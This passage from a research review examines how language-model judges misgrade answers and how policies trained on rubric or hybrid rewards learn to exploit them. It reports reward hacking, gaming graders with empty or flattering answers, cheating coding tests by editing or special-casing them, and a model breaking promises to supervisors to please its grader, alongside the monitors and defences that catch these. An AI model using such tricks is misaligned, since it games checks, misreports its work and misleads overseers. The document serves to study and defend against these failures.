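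If every attempt in a group has the same prompt, a shift that affects all their scores equally cancels out, but the shifts were not all equal. Replacing scores from the standard order with averages over ten orders changed the top-ranked of four answers on 15% to 41% of prompts. Some of these changes may only reflect ties, because repeated readings in one order give mostly whole-number scores.

### Self-preference

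Self-preference is a judge's tendency to overrate its own work, or work by related models. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, measured it in a setting close to a hybrid reward. They turned 5,685 unit tests for 177 programming problems into yes/no criteria. Twelve judges read programs and decided whether each program would pass each test. The researchers checked these answers by running the tests.

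Even with clear, objective criteria, all but a few judges had a higher false positive rate on their own programs than on programs from unrelated models. The ratio of the two rates was 1.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 6.0 for GPT-OSS-120B and 20 for GPT-5. GPT-5 judged 97% of the criteria correctly, so its ratio is probably so high partly because it rarely made mistakes about other models' programs. Bugs in a strong model's programs may also be harder to spot, but GPT-5's ratio was still between 7 and 15 in most comparisons of programs that were about equally hard to judge.

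This problem is more serious when comparing models than when ranking a group of attempts. All the attempts in a GRPO group come from the same policy, so general favouritism raises every score and mostly cancels out. The greater risk for training is that the policy and its judge make the same mistake. The judge may then accept it in every attempt, and the criterion meant to catch it no longer separates good attempts from bad ones. This risk is highest when the judge is a copy of the policy, as in *Grad2Reward*, or the policy itself, as in Behavioral Self-Rewarding.

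### Confident and flattering text

In *Can You Trick the Grader?*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested whether a persuasive sentence could raise the grade of a wrong answer. They had GPT-4o write deliberately flawed solutions to problems from six mathematics benchmarks, then added sentences that had no bearing on correctness, such as a claim that an expert had validated the solution. Fourteen judges scored each solution individually from 0 to 5.

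All 14 judges were susceptible to persuasion, though usually only slightly. The most effective tactic was to say that the solution matched the judge's own past assessments. Across four judges and six benchmarks, this raised the average score in 22 of 24 cases, by a mean of 3.6% in those 22. Appeals to authority worked in 18 cases and appeals to pity in only seven. With the best tactic, Qwen2.5-72B's average score on one benchmark rose from 3.48 to 3.59.

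If the judge gives one of eight failed attempts an extra tenth of a point for being persuasive, and the eight would otherwise tie, GRPO gives that attempt as large an advantage as it would give the only passing attempt in a group of eight. A difference that small would hardly matter in an ordinary evaluation.

Confident wording can also sway pairwise judges. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) made one of two candidates sound more confident, which shifted the probability of the outcome by 4 to 11 percentage points with an ordinary prompt. The evidence that self-praise sways judges comes mainly from training runs. In *Qwen-AgentWorld*, for example, the policy learned to announce that its operations had succeeded.

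### Empty and generic answers

Judges make their most extreme errors when the attempt contains no answer. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, noticed the problem when a training run collapsed and the policy began to write little more than openings such as "Solution". They then tested ten such responses, including a blank space, a colon and "Thought process:". Each judge saw the question, the reference answer and the response, and had to decide whether the response matched the reference, which it never did.

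| Judge | Average false positive rate | Highest for one response on one benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| GPT-o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |

Ordinary validation would not have revealed this, because Qwen2.5-72B agreed closely with people on normal responses (a Cohen's kappa of 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). Repeated judging didn't reliably help. When the same model reasoned step by step and took a majority vote over five verdicts, its false positive rate on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, rose from 88% to 96%.

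A likely cause is that the judge solves the question itself instead of grading the response. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey of attacks on judges, describes this tendency as stronger in larger models. Consistent with this explanation, Qwen2.5-72B's false positive rate on GSM8K fell to zero when Zhao and colleagues removed the question from the prompt. On general reasoning questions it fell only from 62% to 50%, so the explanation is incomplete.

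The test applies directly to single attempts, because asking whether a response matches a reference amounts to a rubric with one criterion. It doesn't measure how often a judge would credit an empty response on a long, specific rubric. The models tested are from 2024 and 2025, and newer judges may do better.

### Whether separate criteria help

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, checked five judges criterion by criterion. The judges graded answers by Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to 1,000 medical and 1,000 science prompts, and the researchers compared their grades with the majority verdict of three frontier models. The percentages below are shares of all the grades:

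| Judge | Medicine: wrongly credited | Medicine: wrongly rejected | Science: wrongly credited | Science: wrongly rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 4.4% | 3.0% | 4.1% | 2.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 4.8% | 3.2% | 5.5% | 2.4% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 5.0% | 4.5% | 5.7% | 3.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 10.3% | 6.8% | 19.8% | 4.4% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 37.1% | 1.0% | 31.0% | 1.5% |

Every judge was more likely to give undeserved credit than to withhold deserved credit, and the weaker judges were much more lenient. Leniency by itself need not distort a ranking. Suppose an attempt truly meets a share $s$ of its criteria, and the judge wrongly credits unmet criteria at a rate $f$ and wrongly rejects met ones at a rate $g$. With equal weights, the expected rubric reward is

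$$\mathbb{E}[r] = (1-g)\,s + f\,(1-s) = f + (1-f-g)\,s.$$

If $f$ and $g$ are the same for every attempt and add up to less than 1, the expected ranking is correct. GRPO's rescaling restores the spread but also amplifies the noise. The ranking goes wrong when the errors depend on the content of the attempt.

Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 cases from four training runs in which the judge wrongly marked a rubric criterion as met, and used GPT-5.4 to classify the reasons. In 36% of cases, the criterion had several parts and the answer met only some of them. In 35%, the judge inferred something that the answer never stated, and in 29%, it accepted a related idea or a general match of topic. A weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as a strong one, but the three types occurred in nearly the same proportions.

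Criteria that combine two requirements cause the most common error. The download rubric has one, which requires the patch to stop at the limit *and* raise `DownloadError`. Splitting it into two criteria would make an unmet requirement harder to overlook. It would help less when the judge sees a comment about waiting longer and assumes that the code does so.

Splitting a rubric into separate criteria doesn't remove self-preference. In another experiment, Pombal and colleagues found about as much of it in rubric grading as in direct scoring, and significantly more in pairwise comparison. Grading one criterion at a time produced slightly more self-preference than grading them all together, but grading them together exposes the scores to the order effects that Xu and colleagues found. The strongest reason to split a rubric is that it makes partial failures easier to catch.

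### The same grader when success is rare

A grader's error rates say little about how far to trust its approvals until one also knows how often attempts succeed. When Tao and colleagues compared graders on 750 hard-to-check mathematics answers, about 51% of the answers were correct. If $p$ is the share of correct attempts, $R$ is the share of them that a grader accepts (its recall) and $F$ is its false positive rate, then

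$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{approved}) = \frac{pR}{pR + (1-p)F}.$$

The last column applies this formula to a task on which only 2% of attempts are correct:

| Grader | Recall | False positive rate | Approvals that are right, 51% correct | Approvals that are right, 2% correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based, strictest | 10.1% | 0.3% | 97.5% | 41% |
| Rule-based, best | 68.4% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
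| Rule-based, third version | 38.6% | 1.6% | 96.1% | 33% |
| Language model trained to check answers | 49.5% | 6.3% | 89.3% | 14% |
| Reward model, threshold 1 | 91.7% | 46.4% | 67.7% | 4% |
| Reward model, threshold 3 | 84.2% | 33.5% | 72.7% | 5% |
| Reward model, threshold 5 | 73.8% | 23.9% | 76.6% | 6% |
| Reward model, threshold 7 | 62.4% | 18.1% | 78.5% | 7% |

If 20 of 1,000 attempts are correct, the reward model at its loosest threshold approves about 18 of the correct ones and 455 of the wrong ones. At its strictest threshold, it still approves about 177 wrong attempts and only 12 correct ones. Wrong approvals outnumber correct ones because there are 49 wrong attempts for every correct one, not because the reward model has become worse at telling them apart.

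Even the perfect score in the table needs some caution, because a small test can't distinguish an excellent checker from a mediocre one when correct attempts are rare. The best rule-based checker accepted none of roughly 364 wrong answers, but a checker with an actual false positive rate of 0.8% would also do that about one time in twenty. If 2% of attempts were correct, only 63% of that checker's approvals would be right.

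The calculation assumes that a grader's error rates stay the same on harder tasks, but they may not. Hopeless failures could be easier to reject than the wrong answers in this test, and sophisticated failures could be harder.

Hybrid rewards lessen the problem by letting the execution check decide which attempts succeed. They don't remove it, because most groups contain no successful attempt. At a 2% success rate, every attempt fails in 72% of groups of sixteen, so the attempt the judge ranks highest in those groups is a failure. HERO's reward model ranked a random pass above a random failure 79% of the time. At that accuracy, when one attempt in a group of sixteen passes, about three of the fifteen failures will rank above it on average. The check can correct that ranking but not the order in which the judge ranks the failures.

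### Ranking failures is a different task

A judge detects success by comparing an attempt with the requirements, but to rank failures it has to estimate how much work remains and whether the approach can lead to a solution. A judge that gives 1 to every correct program and 0 to every other detects success perfectly but can't rank failures.

The judge's target is also less clear. For pairs of failed attempts, Wu and colleagues prompt the judge to predict which behaviour would be more likely to improve future accuracy if training reinforced it. No test or human label supplies the answer at the time. Capable judges also disagree on the simpler question of which failures are near misses, as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5.4 did over Li and colleagues' failed programs.

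The most detailed evidence on judging progress comes from Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *OSWorld-Pro*, who studied agents that operate a computer through its screen. They divided 305 tasks into 2,814 subgoals, most of which an agent can reach only after completing the earlier ones. People labelled every step of the agents' attempts, and the researchers compared those labels with a language model's. The best judge, GPT-5.6-Sol, achieved these macro-F1 scores:

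| Question about each step | Judge | Independent human reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Which subgoal does it target? | 97.0 | 98.4 |
| Is that subgoal feasible? | 61.9 | 91.6 |
| Does the step make progress? | 74.7 | 94.1 |
| Does the step complete the subgoal? | 94.3 | 97.6 |

The judge was nearly as good as a person at recognizing a completed subgoal, but much worse at recognizing progress toward an unfinished one. Its estimate of the share of subgoals completed in an attempt was off by seven percentage points on average, or less than one subgoal in a typical task. That should be accurate enough to tell an agent that failed at the ninth subgoal from one that failed at the first. The estimate is less useful when agents are stuck on the same subgoal, as may happen when a bug fix consists of one difficult step that no agent in the group completes.

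Judges also appear to detect some kinds of bad behaviour much better than others. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) tested several judges on 292 attempts by web agents, 32% of which succeeded. The judges that write out their verdicts had F1 scores of 84% to 90% for needless repetition, but only 27% to 34% for harmful side effects. Only 19 attempts had side effects, so even a few false alarms would lower that score considerably. Still, a judge like this could penalize an agent for running the same search three times and overlook one that deleted the wrong record.

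The judge's input and instructions can matter as much as the choice of model. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, inserted single faults into correct runs of an agent in a simulated support desk. A 14-billion-parameter judge that saw only the customer's request and the agent's final reply flagged 34% to 76% of runs with four kinds of fault. These rates don't show that it detected the faults, because the faults left the reply unchanged and the judge would have flagged the corresponding correct runs equally often. When told to check each step, the same model caught every fault of those kinds and flagged none of 100 correct runs. The perfect score is unlikely to carry over to real software work, which is much messier than a scripted support desk. The comparison with fault-free runs is still worth copying, because without it a judge that flags every run can appear to be good at finding faults.

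## How training comes to exploit a rubric

Tan and colleagues tested their judge on 500 solutions by the starting policy, and its grade matched the majority verdict of three human graders 91.2% of the time. But when they trained a policy on the judge's grades alone, it learned to earn full marks while solving almost none of the problems.

### A run that collapsed

The run used the same mathematics problems and three-level rubric as PAPO, but the answer checker played no part in the reward. It went through three phases:

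| Training steps | Accuracy on OlympiadBench | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0–300 | Rises to 44.0% | No unusual growth |
| 300–600 | Falls to 29.6% | Lengthen rapidly |
| After 600 | Falls to 2.4% within 100 steps | Reach about 6,500 tokens |

The policy had lost a third of its accuracy before the sudden crash began. The decline was not visible in the average reward, which kept rising until it reached its maximum of 1.0.

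Tan and colleagues suggest a feedback loop. Suppose all eight answers to a hard problem are wrong, but one is long and the judge gives it 0.5 while the rest get 0. GRPO then reinforces that answer as strongly as it would a lone correct one. The update makes such long answers more common, including on other problems. The judge then receives more of the answers it tends to misgrade and gives more undeserved credit, which pushes the policy further in the same direction.

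Answers lengthened before accuracy crashed, which fits this explanation. The judge was also less reliable on wrong answers, where the loop would start. The published agreement figures imply that it matched people on about 85% of the answers that the checker marked wrong, compared with 94.6% of those marked correct.

A few answers from the collapsed policy suggest what the judge was rewarding. One problem asks for every positive integer $n$ such that $n^2+1$ divides $n!+1$. The only solution is 1, and the starting policy found it in all three attempts. The collapsed policy began all three of its answers sensibly, but after 1,500 to 2,000 tokens each one switched to the same unrelated exercise about perpendicular vectors and gave its answer, 2. On an easier problem, the collapsed policy still got the right answer every time, though one answer ran to 3,291 tokens. Tan and colleagues conclude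 that the policy had memorized a tidy solution to use when it got stuck. The sample is tiny, but the judge was given a reference solution and could have used it to detect that the answer was to a different question.

Long answers aren't proof of hacking by themselves. Under PAPO, answers grew to about 4,600 tokens while accuracy rose to 52%.

### Wrong grades and missing criteria

A rubric score can rise without any improvement in quality because the judge may credit criteria that the answer doesn't meet, or because the rubric may leave out something that matters, in which case even a perfect judge rewards the wrong things. Mahmoud and colleagues measured both. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 12,519 medical and 19,806 science prompts, once with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and once with the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three frontier models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus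 4.6) applied the same rubrics to the policy's answers on test prompts but had no influence on training.

To measure the first problem, they looked every 25 steps at the criteria that the training judge had just begun to credit. The exploitation rate is the weighted share of these that all three panel members reject:

$$\text{exploitation rate} = \frac{\sum_k w_k N_k J_k}{\sum_k w_k N_k}.$$

Here $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$, $N_k$ is 1 if the judge credits the criterion now but did not at the previous checkpoint, and $J_k$ is 1 if the whole panel rejects it.

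| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rises from 39% to 65% | Rises from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

With the weaker judge, GPT-4o-mini, most of the policy's apparent improvement late in training came from criteria that were wrongly credited. In science, nearly two thirds of the first newly credited criteria were already wrongly credited, so the policy didn't need to discover a clever exploit. The later rise in this rate is harder to interpret, because the rate goes up when real improvements run out, even if the number of wrong credits stays the same. But the panel's score leveled off while GPT-4o-mini's kept climbing, so false credit accounted for much of the later gain. The kinds of error hardly changed during training.

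HealthBench results were similar. With the weaker judge, the policy's score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. With the stronger judge, the score was still improving when training ended. Larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, also peaked and then declined with the weaker judge, so the problem isn't specific to a small policy. Each setting had only one training run.

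Mahmoud and colleagues also found a way to spot the peak without a panel. They put the rubric in the policy's prompt, sampled ten answers, and measured how much less probable those answers became once the rubric was gone:

$$\Delta = \operatorname{mean}\big(\ell_{\text{without rubric}} - \ell_{\text{with rubric}}\big),$$

where $\ell$ is the average log-probability per token. A value near zero means that the policy already answers much as it would with the rubric in view. In all four main runs, $\Delta$ peaked within 100 steps of the panel's score, whereas the training judge's reward peaked at or near the end. This makes it a useful signal for when to stop, although it can't reveal what the rubric itself leaves out.

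That second problem remained with the stronger judge. In medicine, panel members preferred the trained policy to the original on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they did not. On a seven-point scale, the trained policy gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness.

About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a particular format. Only 8.6% depended on avoiding errors or unwanted content. Listing what a good answer should mention is much easier than listing every way it could mislead. Training raised the share of satisfied criteria from 27.6% to 42.5% for those that rewarded including something, but lowered it from 51.6% to 49.6% for those that depended on avoiding something.

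The changes in overall quality, as judged without a rubric, give a rough idea of how much a better judge can do:

| Domain | Trained with GPT-4o-mini | Trained with GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | −2.26 | −0.95 |
| Science | −1.65 | −0.31 |

The stronger judge removed 58% of the decline in medicine and 81% in science, but it still gave some false credit, and the policy still ended up worse than it started. It is unclear how much of the remaining decline comes from the rubrics, because the two causes overlap.

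The ratings without a rubric also come from language models, which can be biased. A preference for longer answers would have favored the trained policy, so that bias can't explain the result. Asking the judges to rate conciseness may have made them harsher on long answers, but this is less likely to explain the drop in factual correctness. The improvement on HealthBench is inconclusive too, because 76% of that benchmark's weight also goes to criteria that reward the presence of content.

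Arunkumar, Gandhudi and Gangadharan (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, found the same weakness in a setting where they could calculate the true reward. Their model had to give the reasons behind decisions made under an access policy, and a program could list every minimal set of sufficient reasons. They trained the model with deliberately flawed checkers. One tested only whether the reasons were sufficient, so the model could pad its answers with unnecessary ones. The checker's score reached 0.940, while the true score fell from 0.731 to 0.667 on 96 test cases. No language model graded that run, so the flaw lay entirely in what the checker measured.

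### Which flaws training finds first

In an ordinary run, several biases act at once and nobody knows the true quality of the answers. Wang and colleagues got around this by adding one known bias at a time to a judge. If an answer had a chosen feature, such as particular words or praise for itself, its reward rose by 0.5:

$$J_{\text{biased}} = J_{\text{clean}} + 0.5\,b, \qquad b \in \{0, 1\}.$$

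They trained Qwen3-4B with four biases on each of two datasets, VerInstruct (instruction following) and HealthBench. They dated the start of hacking to the point where the biased and clean rewards had clearly separated and the feature had become common among high-scoring answers. This happened in six of the eight runs:

| Favored feature | Dataset | Hacking starts at step | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
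| Blessing phrases | HealthBench | 68 | 1.02 |
| Specific words | HealthBench | 91 | 0.91 |
| Specific words | VerInstruct | 116 | 1.09 |
| A specific format | VerInstruct | 301 | 0.86 |
| Self-praise | HealthBench | 460 | 0.57 |
| Self-praise | VerInstruct | 478 | 0.53 |
| Blessing phrases | VerInstruct | Never | – |
| A specific format | HealthBench | Never | – |

The odds ratio compares how often the feature appeared in good and bad answers during the first 60 steps. If $p_{\text{good}}$ and $p_{\text{bad}}$ are the shares of those answers that had it,

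$$\text{OR} = \frac{p_{\text{good}}/(1-p_{\text{good}})}{p_{\text{bad}}/(1-p_{\text{bad}})}.$$

A ratio below 1 means the feature was more common in bad answers. Hacking started later when the ratio was lower, perhaps because ordinary training at first worked against such features. The pattern is clear within each dataset, but it comes from only six runs.

The self-praise bias took hold last on both datasets but did the most damage. On IFBench, a test of instruction following, the policy scored 23.7 after training with this bias, compared with 33.3 after training with the clean judge. On HealthBench, it scored 36.1 instead of 47.4. Both scores were lower than before training. Once hacking had started, a bias seemed to spread faster when the policy could produce the favored feature more easily. The policy produced the specific format only 66% of the time when asked, and the bias toward that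 format spread the most slowly.

These injected biases are much cruder than the small preferences that tests of real judges usually find. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found*, studied flaws that judges already had, such as accepting a lone "{" as a correct answer. Lyu and colleagues predicted that a policy would first exploit the flaw with the highest *exposure*:

$$\text{exposure} = N \times p \times F,$$

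where $N$ is the number of attempts per training step, $p$ is the share of attempts that contain the pattern, and $F$ is the share of these that the judge accepts. With 256 attempts per step, a pattern that appears 2% of the time and gets past the judge half the time earns about 2.6 rewards per step. One that appears 0.3% of the time earns only 0.7, even if the judge accepts it 90% of the time.

The prediction was right in all 12 main runs in which exploitation occurred, whereas picking the pattern the judge accepted most often would have been right in only six. Testing only the judge is therefore not enough to tell which of its flaws training will exploit. The policy almost never produced these patterns naturally (19 times in 174,760 answers), so the researchers first had to train it to produce them. Without that preparation, no exploitation appeared in 300 steps.

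Their most important result for tasks with rare success is that exploitation occurred in 12 of 21 prepared runs on hard problems, which the original policy had solved once or twice in eight attempts, but in none of 12 runs on easy problems. GRPO reinforces a success more strongly when it is rare, even if it is false. In a group of eight, an exploit gets an advantage of 2.65 if it is the only answer the judge accepts, but 0.58 if the judge accepts six. In Lyu and colleagues' runs, the advantage was on average about 2.6 times as large on hard problems as on easy ones.

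### Detecting the start of hacking

Wang and colleagues knew when hacking had started, so they could test whether a language-model agent could find that point from the training logs. The agent saw the prompts, answers, rubrics and overall scores, but not the clean reward or the injected bias. It compared early answers with late ones, guessed what shortcut had appeared, wrote code to count its occurrences, and then narrowed down when it began to spread.

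The best version's estimate of when hacking began was off by 20 steps on average across the six runs. Most of that error came from the format bias run, where its estimate was 82 steps late but still within the reference range because hacking began so gradually. General coding agents given the same logs were off by 33 to 70 steps on average. Two simpler monitors, which examined each training step separately, missed three of the six cases, probably because a change in style is hard to recognize without an earlier answer to compare it with.

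This is promising for diagnosing a run that has gone wrong. It is less informative about early warning, because the agent could use answers from late in the run to work out what had changed. The comparison also includes only runs with hacking, so it doesn't measure how often the agent would raise false alarms on healthy runs.

### Exploiting the tests

Execution checks can be exploited too. *Coding or Cheating* (2026) lists known methods, including changing or deleting tests, writing special cases for the test inputs, and making a program exit early with a success status. An agent may also find the real fix in a repository's history if the people who built the task forgot to remove it.

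In *The Verification Horizon* (2026), the Qwen Team describes how common such behavior can become. The team had already removed later commits from the repositories and blocked internet access for tasks that didn't need it. It then trained a coding model with and without a monitor, which read the record of each attempt and penalized shortcuts such as looking up the original fix. These are averages over three versions of SWE-bench:

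| Result | Without monitor | With monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the tests | 68.8% | 61.1% |
| Passed with a detected shortcut | 28.6% | 0.6% |
| Passed without one | 40.2% | 60.5% |

The model that cheated scored almost eight points higher on the tests, but its honest success rate was 20 points lower. The size of the 20-point gap depends on the monitor, which both shaped the training and counted the violations, so any shortcut it missed counts as an honest pass.

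Agents also write code that fits the tests too closely when they are working on a task rather than being trained. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 30 large programming projects with visible tests for individual features and hidden tests that combined those features. Every model could pass nearly all the visible tests, but many of the programs failed the hidden ones. In one extreme case, an agent wrote a 2,900-line "compiler" that just looked up the expected outputs. The worst gaps between visible and hidden results grew by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in project size. Weaker models had larger gaps, which suggests that many programs failed because the agents couldn't make the parts work together, not because they cheated.

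Weak tests don't always lead to growing exploitation. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, trained small models on 250 short Python tasks, using either the original suites of about three tests or roughly a hundred extra tests per task. The original tests inflated the reward by 8.37 points, and nearly half of the wrongly rewarded programs contained verified bugs. But the share of wrongly rewarded programs did not grow over 400 steps, and in the main comparison, the models trained with and without the extra tests finished within 0.2 points of each other on new tasks.

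Zhang's models had 1 to 1.5 billion parameters and wrote short functions, whereas the Qwen Team's agent could search files, run commands and sometimes use the internet. The agent had many more ways to cheat, which may explain much of the difference.

### Whether a hybrid reward helps

Adding a correctness check can prevent a rubric from dominating training. When Tan and colleagues multiplied the judge's grade by the checker's result, accuracy did not collapse and answers stayed below about 1,700 tokens. Wrong answers received zero reward, so the feedback loop could not start. This also meant that the rubric could not help in groups where every answer failed.

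A correctness reward isn't enough if a second reward can still reinforce wrong answers at full strength. In one control run, Tan and colleagues kept PAPO's reward for correct answers but replaced the judge's grades with answer length, normalized over the whole group instead of over the correct answers only. Accuracy peaked at 43.1% and ended at 1.7%. Length is a much worse measure of quality than a rubric score, but the run shows that a reliable checker can't always make up for a bad second reward.

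Lyu and colleagues' results suggest that a policy is most likely to learn an exploit on hard problems, where often every attempt in a group fails and only the judge's grades count. Capping the reward for failures, as Wu and colleagues did with leave-one-out advantages, should reduce this risk. But their policy often succeeded, so their runs didn't test the cap when almost every attempt fails.

The two kinds of exploitation can also interact. Rules that keep every pass above every failure protect the policy from a judge's mistakes, but they also prevent the judge from scoring a fraudulent pass below a failure. Under HERO's rule with a range of 0.05, an agent that edits the tests to pass gets at least 0.95, even if the judge detects the edit, while an honest failure gets at most 0.05. A product reward or a veto could let the judge cancel the false pass, but could also let it cancel a real one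 by mistake.

For web pages, the Qwen Team combined execution and judgment differently, by having a program click through each page and giving the judge a record of what happened. When judges had graded only the code and fixed screenshots, the policy had learned to write longer and longer code to raise its score. With the record, answer length stayed stable and test scores were higher. The judge could still misread the record, but extra code no longer helped unless it changed how the page behaved.

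None of these experiments measured exploitation of the tests and of the rubric in the same hybrid run. There is good evidence that a checker can limit rubric hacking when its result overrides the rubric score, and that a judge or monitor can catch some cheating on tests. It is still unknown how often a policy would learn to exploit both at once.

### Learning what graders want

A policy might also learn something more general than a single trick, namely to work out what its grader rewards and do that. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, looked for this tendency in checkpoints from one training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. They fine-tuned copies of each checkpoint on invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leaders wanted honesty, and in the other the preferences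 were reversed. Each copy then had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to finish a coding task. The table shows how often it broke the promise:

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The later checkpoint was much more sensitive to what the documents said about the grader. The trend was similar when the conflict was only about coding style, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. On average across 14 coding evaluations, the grader's influence grew during training, while results for conflicts that didn't involve the grader changed much less. The increase was small or uncertain on some of the evaluations.

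The study covers a single training run and doesn't compare rubrics with tests, so it can't show whether a hybrid reward makes this tendency stronger or weaker. If the tendency is general, fixing one flaw in a rubric may only shift the policy toward whatever the new version rewards.

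## Defences against rubric exploitation

Developers can fix a rubric before training, change how it enters the reward during training, or let an execution check override it. Most experiments on the first two approaches used open-ended questions that have no execution check, such as requests for medical advice. For hybrid rewards, those results matter most when every attempt in a group fails, because the check then can't distinguish between the attempts.

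### Attacking a rubric before training

RubricArmor, which Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe in *Rubric Armor*, looks for bad answers that a rubric would reward and then repairs the rubric. For each task, it works as follows:

1. A model writes a rubric from the task alone.
2. An attacker model writes an answer that should meet every criterion but fail the task, and names the defect.
3. A verifier grades the answer. If it earns full marks, a quality judge that can't see the rubric decides whether the defect is real and serious.
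4. A repair model revises the rubric. The revision stands only if the flawed answer now loses marks and a reviewer finds the other valid criteria intact.
5. The loop runs for up to seven rounds, or until three in a row produce no accepted revision.

In one example, the rubric for a question about the capital of France checks only that the answer names Paris. An answer that places Paris in Asia gets full marks until the repair adds a check for that error.

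The repaired rubrics picked the better of two answers 77.1% of the time across nine test sets, compared with 70.1% for the original rubrics and 74.0% for the best rival method. Accuracy fell to 71.7% when the attacker only described possible defects instead of writing out a complete bad answer. The rubrics hardly grew (from 4.4 to 4.7 criteria on one benchmark), so the gain came from better criteria, not longer lists.

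The researchers then trained three small policies on 2,000 chat requests. Compared with unrepaired rubrics, repaired ones raised the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of instruction following, from 18.2% to 24.3% for the weakest policy and from 41.7% to 42.4% for the strongest. RubricArmor had the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons, but these covered only finished policies, so they don't show whether reward and quality diverged during training. The training judge, GPT-4.1-mini, and the test judge, GPT-4.1, are also closely related and may miss the same flaws.

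The method can miss rubric flaws that matter on hard tasks. An attack counts only if the bad answer earns full marks, but when every attempt in a group fails, the attempts usually earn partial marks and only their order matters. A rubric could withstand every attack and still rank a program that is far from passing above one that nearly passes. An attacker could instead search for pairs ranked in the wrong order, but something would have to confirm which program was closer to passing, and judges are not good at that.

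### Testing rubrics on impossible tasks

*ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie et al., 2026) measured how often generated rubrics reward answers that deserve no credit. In each of its 169 tasks, the question demands a conclusion that a small set of documents can't support, so an honest answer has to say so. Eleven models wrote rubrics from the questions and documents. For each rubric, Claude Opus 5 wrote an answer designed to score well, and Claude Haiku 4.5 graded it alongside an honest answer. Opus 5 also checked the designed answer against a list of supported and unsupported claims. A rubric counted as exploited if a dishonest answer scored at least as high as the honest one.

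On the 150 tasks used to compare all eleven models, the share of exploited rubrics ranged from 8% for Opus 5 to 26% for GPT-5.4-mini. One question asked for the exact probability that ivermectin prevents certain COVID-19 outcomes. The documents reported no prevention trials, and the rubric counted this as evidence for a probability of 0.0%. An answer of 0.0% scored 100 out of 100, while the honest answer scored 36.

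These rates depend heavily on which model decides that an answer is dishonest. The researchers took 45 of Opus 5's rubrics for harder tasks, kept the answers and grades fixed, and changed that model. The share of exploited rubrics was 33% with Opus 5, 67% with Gemini 3.8 Flash and 76% with GPT-5.6-sol. The 8–26% range may therefore be too low, although one of the benchmark's authors rated 40 answers blind and agreed with Opus 5 on 38.

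Whether a rubric gets exploited also depends largely on chance. When Claude Opus 4.8 wrote six rubrics for each of the 45 harder tasks, 27 tasks had a mixture of exploited and unexploited rubrics. It might therefore help to write several rubrics and attack each one before choosing. Telling the rubric writer to reward faithful use of the evidence lowered the exploited share for all three models tested (from 67% to 49% for Claude Sonnet 5), but many rubrics were still weak. Rubrics built from the list of supported and unsupported claims were never exploited in 45 tasks, though this is partly because the final check used the same list.

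Qin and colleagues did not train a policy on these rubrics. In a milder test, a model that couldn't see the rubric answered 18 of the harder tasks five times each. On 13 tasks, at least one answer was honest, and the rubric always ranked an honest answer highest. On the other five, no answer was honest. Those five resemble an all-fail group, since reinforcing the top-ranked answer would reinforce a dishonest one however the rubric ranked them.

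### Dropping criteria at random

If a criterion is in the reward at every step, so is any shortcut that satisfies it. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, therefore leave out a random share $f$ of the criteria each time they compute a reward:

$$\tilde r = \frac{\sum_j m_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j m_j w_j},$$

where $m_j$ is 1 if criterion $j$ stays and 0 if it goes. At least three criteria always stay. Every attempt in a group faces the same subset, because otherwise two equally good attempts could get different rewards. The judge still grades the full rubric in one call, so the method needs no extra judging.

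They trained Qwen3 models on medical and science questions with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. The rubrics were long, averaging about 30 criteria in medicine and 27 in science. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o-mini and a gold judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded the policy's answers to separate test questions. The table shows scores for the 8-billion-parameter model, averaged over steps 400–600 except in the last column:

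| Domain | Criteria dropped | Training judge | Gold judge | Best gold score in the run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | None | 68.5% | 28.2% | 31.2% |
| Medicine | 30% | 67.9% | 29.2% | 30.9% |
| Medicine | 50% | 68.5% | 30.1% | 31.5% |
| Science | None | 87.6% | 50.4% | 67.5% |
| Science | 30% | 86.7% | 56.8% | 69.4% |
| Science | 50% | 86.9% | 57.4% | 69.8% |

Dropout raised scores under the gold judge by up to 2 points in medicine and 7 in science, but a developer who saw only the training judge's scores would see no effect.

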